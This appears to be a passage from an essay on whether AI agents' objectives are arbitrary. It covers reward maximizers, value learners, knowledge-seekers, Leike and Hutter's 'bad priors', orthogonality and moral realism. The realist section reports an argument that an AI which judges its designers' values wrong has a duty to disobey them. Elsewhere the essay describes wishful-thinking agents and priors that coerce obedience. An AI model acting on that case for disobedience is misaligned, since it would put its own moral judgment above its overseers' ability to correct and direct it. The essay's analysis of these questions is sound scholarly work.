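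An objective can be arbitrary in one of these ways without being arbitrary in the others. Evolution produced the human taste for salt, so nobody chose it, but a person without it would not be irrational. An employer who tells an assistant to buy whatever the customer ordered has chosen the assistant's goal, but evidence can settle what that goal requires.

Immunity to wireheading does not make an objective less arbitrary in any of these ways. *Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) considers a world-state utility agent that scores a world by how many paperclips it contains. The agent has no reason to tape a picture of paperclips to its camera, because that would not add any paperclips to the world. But rationality does not require anyone to want paperclips, a designer chose the goal, and no observation would show that paperclips matter more than staples. The results on tampering hold equally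 for an agent that wants to win at chess and one that wants to lose, so they give no reason to prefer either goal.

Redefining the objective could also make it more arbitrary. If pleasant experience were the only thing of value, an agent that wireheaded itself into constant pleasure might have a less arbitrary goal than one that refused.

### What someone still has to choose

Each kind of agent leaves a different choice open:

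| Agent | What remains to choose | A different choice |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximizer | Who or what issues the reward | A judge who rewards losing |
| Observation-utility maximizer | The function U | A U that gives 1 to reported losses |
| World-state utility agent | The description to match to the learned model | Counting staples as paperclips |
| Value learner | The candidate functions, their prior and the likelihood | Reading a polite refusal as a yes |
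| Knowledge-seeking agent | The model class, the prior and the measure of knowledge | Treating every sequence of coin flips as a separate environment |

Whoever controls the reward chooses a reward maximizer's objective. In the 2014 version of his paper, Orseau argues that AIXI is not fully autonomous because some "teacher" must define its tasks by giving rewards, and that AIXI is therefore arguably an incomplete definition of a generally intelligent agent. Hutter wanted people to have this control. The teacher can change its mind in any cycle, whereas the designer of an observation-utility maximizer chooses once, before the agent starts. Every behavior fits some U, so the form of the agent doesn't limit the designer's choice.

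A world-state utility agent needs a description of what matters, and even simple descriptions leave a lot unspecified. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, asks what counts as a paperclip. Staples might count, or C-clamps, or clips 20 nanometers long, or clips in a computer simulation. So might clips that could never hold paper because the agent has turned all the paper, and everyone who might use it, into clips. Showing the agent a sample and asking for "things like this" doesn't help, because someone must still specify which similarities matter.

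The agent's model can involve a further choice, because no agent can track every particle. It has to decide which features of the world are relevant, and Petersen suspects that it can do this only on the basis of its goals. An agent that learns which features to track might learn ones that make its goals easier to achieve, or ones that merely make them look achieved. A world-state utility agent could therefore fall into something like wishful thinking without tampering with its sensors.

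### Two likelihoods for the same evidence

A value learner uses evidence to select its utility function, but its objective still depends on the designer's choices, because the evidence has an effect only through the likelihood, which the designer supplies.

Suppose a robot is serving dinner and considers two utility functions equally probable. One assigns value to leaving a guest's plate alone, because the guest has had enough, and the other assigns value to refilling it. The robot offers more food and the guest refuses. Where people are plain-spoken, 90% of guests who have had enough refuse, but only 10% of those who want more do. Where manners require hungry guests to refuse and satisfied guests to accept a little, the figures are reversed.

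| Assumed custom | Chance of refusal if the guest has had enough | Chance of refusal if the guest wants more | Probability of "had enough" after one refusal | After five refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-spoken | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.99998 |
| Polite | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.00002 |

With even prior odds, one refusal gives a posterior probability of 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9. Swapping the likelihoods gives 0.1. If two robots with these opposite likelihoods treat each refusal as independent evidence, further refusals make them more certain of opposite conclusions, even though they see the same thing.

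A bad prior is a less serious problem here than a reversed likelihood, which evidence cannot overcome. A robot that assumes the plain-spoken custom but starts with only 1% confidence that the guest has had enough reaches 88% after three refusals and 99.8% after five. Evidence can overcome a bad prior in this way as long as the prior doesn't rule out the right answer.

The designer could let the robot learn the custom as well. If the robot considers both customs equally likely, it learns nothing about the guest from a refusal, just as the chess learner learned nothing from a capture once it thought the player equally likely to choose good moves or bad ones. The robot could learn more by watching whether guests who refused eat again when they get home. To interpret what it saw, it would need another likelihood, again supplied by its designer.

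### Knowledge as an objective goal

According to Aslanides, one reason to study knowledge-seeking agents is that they do not depend on arbitrary rewards or utility functions. He writes that knowledge is an objective quantity "up to a choice of model class and prior", and credits the idea to Orseau. The model class is the set of environments that the agent considers possible.

There is a good argument that the knowledge-seeker's objective is less arbitrary. Every agent in the theory needs a model class and a prior to predict anything. The knowledge-seeker calculates its utility from those same beliefs, so its designer does not have to supply a teacher, a function U or a likelihood for values. Its goal also does not single out any particular thing in the world, such as paperclips, and the agent cannot decide what it will find, because that depends on the environment.

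The designer still has to choose a horizon and a measure of knowledge. The measure matters because the square and Shannon versions of the agent will watch random noise forever, and the information-gain version will not. Information gain is the natural choice if "knowledge" has its ordinary meaning, so leaving the choice of measure to the designer seems fairly harmless.

The prior is more troublesome because it determines how much information an agent expects from each observation. Suppose there are two levers, and each always outputs its own fixed but unknown bit. One information-seeker thinks that lever A is equally likely to output 0 or 1 and is 99% sure that lever B outputs 0. It expects to learn 1 bit from pulling A and 0.08 bits from pulling B, so it pulls A. Another agent with these beliefs swapped pulls B. Both agents end up knowing the same things if they have time for two pulls,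 but with only one pull they learn different things, and each has done the best it could by its own measure.

How much an agent's prior can distort its choices is therefore the main test of the claim that knowledge is objective.

### Priors that make an agent misbehave

Solomonoff's prior depends on a programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Formally, the language is a *universal Turing machine*, an idealized computer that can run any program. The choice of language makes little difference for pure prediction, because switching languages changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant and so adds only a limited number of mistakes when the agent predicts a computable sequence.

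*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that no such guarantee exists for an agent that acts. A predictor sees what happens next whatever it predicted, but an agent never sees the results of actions it did not take. Two of the paper's constructions show how bad the consequences can be.

In the *indifference prior*, every program begins with some extra bits. Suppose the agent acts only once and can choose 0 or 1. If the extra bit is 0, the rest of the program receives the agent's real action. If it is 1, the program receives the opposite action. Both versions have the same length and so the same weight. Whichever action the agent takes, half the weight belongs to programs that receive a 0 and half to programs that receive a 1, so the agent expects the same results from both actions. An agent that lives for m cycles needs m extra bits, one for each action.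 Every policy is then optimal under the agent's beliefs, and the agent's behavior depends only on how it breaks ties.

The *dogmatic prior* makes the agent follow any computable policy π that someone picks. It mixes an ordinary universal prior with one extra environment, which behaves just as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, the extra environment gives it a reward of 0 forever. Leike and Hutter call this "hell". The mixture is

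½ × (the extra environment) + ε/2 × (the ordinary prior)

where ε is a small number. While the agent obeys, both parts predict the same observations, so nothing it sees can change their relative weights. These stay at 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.1, the agent is about 91% sure that disobedience leads to hell. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the average future reward it expects from disobeying is at most 0.091. It therefore obeys as long as it expects an average of more than 0.1 from following π.

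For example, an agent might earn a reward of 1 for each bit it correctly predicts in a sequence. If π gets only every third bit right, the agent will follow it and earn about 1/3 per bit, although random guessing would earn 1/2. An agent with a horizon of one cycle is unaffected in this task, because the threat concerns later rewards, which it does not count.

These results also undermine the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent possible agent. Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the top score if the measure and the agent use the same language. If the languages differ, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. If the measure uses a suitable language, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

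*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a third example, the *Gödel prior*, which prevents a computable version of AIXI called AIXItl from taking any action.

Leike and Hutter agree that the languages in their constructions are unnatural. But requiring a natural language doesn't yet exclude such priors, because nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". One attempt weighted each language by how easily other languages could simulate it and looked for a stable set of weights, but none exists. Another idea is to require that short programs can translate between the chosen language and a reference language, but someone then has to choose the reference language. This requirement can also still allow a dogmatic language. With ε = 0.1, running ordinary programs in the dogmatic language takes only four extra bits, and a short program can translate in the other direction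 if π is a simple policy.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which extends AIXI to agents that are part of their environment, still treats the choice of model class and prior as the main remaining question for its agents.

### How a knowledge-seeker copes with a bad prior

Leike and Hutter's theorems concern agents that maximize reward, but the indifference prior also affects the square and Shannon knowledge-seekers. Their utility depends only on how probable their observations were, and under this prior their actions do not change those probabilities. Such an agent would never in its life have a reason to prefer one experiment to another.

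The dogmatic prior works less well on a knowledge-seeker. Suppose an information-seeker is 99.9% sure that if it departs from π, it will see a blank screen forever. Disobeying once would tell it whether this is true, which is worth about 0.011 bits, plus whatever it could then learn if the threat were false. It obeys only while it expects to learn more than this by following π. A reward maximizer can receive a reward of 0.5 per cycle forever, but an information-seeker whose initial uncertainty is finite can learn only a finite amount by obeying, so it eventually disobeys.

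This fits Orseau and colleagues' result that the information-seeking agent works for any prior over a countable model class. Leike and Hutter recommend reducing the prior's influence on AIXI by adding exploration like that of knowledge-seeking agents.

The claim that knowledge is an objective goal therefore holds up fairly well in the long run. Over a limited life, however, the prior can determine what the agent studies and whether any of it is useful. The choice of model class matters however long the agent lives, because the agent cannot come to believe in an environment outside that class.

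### Why an agent should want knowledge

Even if everyone agreed on how to measure knowledge, an agent might have no reason to want it. Reversing the sign of Ring and Orseau's utility function gives u(h) = ρ(h), and an agent with this objective prefers to rule out as little as possible. It obeys the same two equations as the knowledge-seeker and plans just as well, so an agent can be rational without preferring knowledge to ignorance.

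In Muehlhauser's interview, Orseau argues for knowledge as a goal on the grounds that it unifies epistemic and instrumental rationality (forming accurate beliefs and achieving one's goals), since a knowledge-seeker never has to choose between exploring and using what it knows. But this conflict disappears only because the designer made learning the agent's sole goal. An agent that wanted only to move pawns would likewise never have to choose between moving pawns and pursuing its goal.

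A more practical reason is that knowledge is useful for almost any purpose. *Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration* (2011) describes simulated agents that explored to reduce the information missing from their models of the world. At several points, the agents stopped exploring and used their models to reach target states in as few steps as possible and to collect rewards. The exploration strategy gave them an advantage across a range of tasks they had not been trained on.

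This supports wanting knowledge as a means. An agent with some other goal will already gather information whenever it expects it to help achieve that goal, as the agent with two levers did in the first worked example. The usefulness of knowledge does not explain why an agent should, like a knowledge-seeker, keep gathering information that it could never use for anything else.

Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, distinguish two classes of objective to explain why some agents seek information. *Evidence objectives* correspond to ordinary reward or utility maximization. *Divergence objectives* minimize the gap between the distribution of futures an agent expects and the distribution it desires, which leads the agent to seek information.

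For example, suppose the desired distribution is 80% red lights and 20% blue lights. An agent could maximize expected utility, with the logarithm of each color's desired probability as its utility. It would make the light red every time, since −0.32 is better than −2.32. An agent that minimizes the divergence between the distributions would aim for red 80% of the time, where the divergence is 0, because red every time has a divergence of 0.32 bits. The divergence is

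Σ Q · log₂(Q / P) = −(entropy of Q) − Σ Q · log₂ P

where Q is the expected distribution and P the desired one. The entropy term rewards futures that the agent cannot predict, which gives it a reason to explore that the utility maximizer lacks. So whether an agent wants information for its own sake depends on which class of objective its designer picks. With a divergence objective, the designer must also choose P.

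### The Humean view

These examples fit the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume's view that reason can find the means to an end but cannot determine which final ends to have. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) applies this view to AI. On this view, a very capable system would use its intelligence to achieve its goals and would not conclude that they are pointless, so becoming smarter would not automatically give it good goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's related *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal. *General purpose intelligence* describes this thesis as narrower than Hume's because it concerns only the ability to solve problems, not reason in general.

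Petersen's version of the Humean argument applies directly to value learners. If an agent changes its final goal for a reason, it must be judging the old goal by some further standard, and that standard was its real final goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and does not count as learning. It therefore seems impossible to learn a final goal.

Dewey's value learner fits this argument well. It maximizes the fixed function Ū, which its prior and likelihood determine. Bostrom calls the standard by which such an agent judges candidate functions a *value criterion*, such as "maximize the values described in this envelope". He accepts that the agent's final goal never changes, only its beliefs about that goal. On the Humean view, then, the designer cannot determine from evidence which envelope to use, even though the agent can learn from evidence what is in it.

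Petersen thinks agents can reason about their final goals, because those goals are often vague. In Charles Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, Scrooge gives up hoarding money and comes to value good cheer. One could describe this as finding a better means to the happiness he always wanted, but "happiness" is so vague that working out what it consists of is hard to distinguish from learning a new goal. According to *specificationism*, reasoning about ends consists partly in making vague ends more precise. Petersen suggests that agents should do this by seeking overall coherence among their beliefs and goals, any of which may be revised.

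His example is the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between staying at Columbia University and moving to Harvard. Petersen invents some scores:

| | Research | Comfort | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 |

Harvard wins 67 to 61 with weights of 5, 3 and 2, but Columbia wins 69 to 61 with weights of 3, 3 and 4. People agonize over such choices because they think some weights are better than others. Petersen takes this as a sign that the separate values point to a further value that is not yet fully specified.

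Seeking coherence among one's goals is plausible as a description of how people deliberate, but it still needs a starting point. Petersen grants that coherence itself could be described as the agent's true, fixed and unlearnable goal. He also accepts that no agent can seek only coherence, because it needs other goals to make coherent. His proposed agent would start with many simple goals, and he admits that finding the right mixture would be very hard. A coherent agent can also be monstrous, as in the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a Caligula who consistently tries to maximize suffering.

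Petersen had earlier tried to show that coherence leads to ethics anyway. He argued that a paperclip maximizer that needs to learn what counts as a paperclip would consult the goals of the people who built it. Because software can be copied and split, the maximizer would see no sharp line between its future selves and other agents. It would therefore look for a goal that fits with everyone's goals, which is close to ethical reasoning. He gave this about a 30% chance of holding for superintelligences in general, and excluded agents whose goals are simple enough to specify completely in advance.

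The weakest step in the argument is the move from an agent's successors to its makers. An agent has a reason to give its successors its own goals, because their actions will affect whether those goals are achieved. It has no comparable reason to adopt its makers' goals, since nothing it does can change what they have already done. An agent whose criterion refers to its makers' intentions will consult those intentions, but the designer chose that criterion.

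### The realist view

*Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if realism is correct, people discover good and bad instead of inventing them, and an AI could discover them too. The AI would then share human values only so far as those values are correct. If it found that its designers' list of values was wrong, it would have a duty to disobey the designers.

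If this is right, a value learner's target need not be arbitrary. One of the candidate functions could be correct regardless of what the designers want, and observations could be evidence for it. The designers would still choose a likelihood, but that choice could be mistaken, just as a theory of how a thermometer works can be mistaken.

The realist has to explain how moral facts affect what the agent observes. *Against Coercion* compares moral truths to mathematical ones. If a camera would record the same images whichever moral theory was true, every theory would have the same likelihood, and the learner's posterior would equal its prior however long it watched. A realist can reply that careful human judgments tend to track moral truth, just as mathematicians' agreement is good evidence for a theorem. People might then condemn cruelty with probability 0.9 if it is wrong and 0.1 if it isn't.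 A skeptic who thinks evolution would have produced the same judgments either way would assign equal likelihoods and learn nothing about morality from those judgments.

The philosopher Peter Railton takes a different approach in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), which asks whether artificial systems could reliably detect and respond to ethically relevant features of situations. He suggests that this ability may be so closely tied to the ability to respond to evidence that removing one would damage the other, and he bases this partly on the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, because they pick up knowledge and values together from human writing.

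A model can learn values and knowledge together in training without either requiring the other. A model trained on the writings of a cruel society might acquire a great deal of knowledge along with cruel values. Whoever chooses a language model's training texts is therefore partly choosing its objective.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung replies to Railton that understanding morality is different from caring about it. A paperclip maximizer might write excellent ethics papers and have no motive to act on them, because changing its goal would usually mean fewer paperclips. Dung also considers an argument from the mathematician Olle Häggström that adds two premises to moral realism: that moral truths are knowable, and that anyone who sincerely judges an action to be right has some motivation to do it (*internalism*). *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs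 general intelligence distinction* (2021) uses "Moral Realism Tall Order" for the assumption that the right combination of such views holds, and stresses that all of them are highly contested. In a 2020 survey, 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned toward moral realism, but only 41% accepted or leaned toward internalism.

Dung argues that even if internalism were true, it would not guarantee good behavior. Internalists hold that a person who calls killing wrong but feels no reluctance to kill isn't making a genuine moral judgment. The same would be true of a superintelligence that called killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, but internalism would do nothing to prevent such a machine.

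This objection has less force against a value learner. A paperclip maximizer needs some reason to start caring about the moral truth, but a value learner's designers can supply the motivation by building it to maximize whichever function is correct. Whether internalism is true then does not matter, and Humeans and realists disagree only about whether any final end is correct independently of a criterion that someone has already adopted.

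Humeans who reject this premise can still use value learners, because there are facts about what a guest or a customer wants. But if two designers disagree about what is ultimately valuable and give their agents opposite likelihoods, the Humean will say that they have built agents with different goals, while the realist will say that at least one of them has made an error. To show which designer is wrong, the realist would need evidence that does not presuppose either likelihood.
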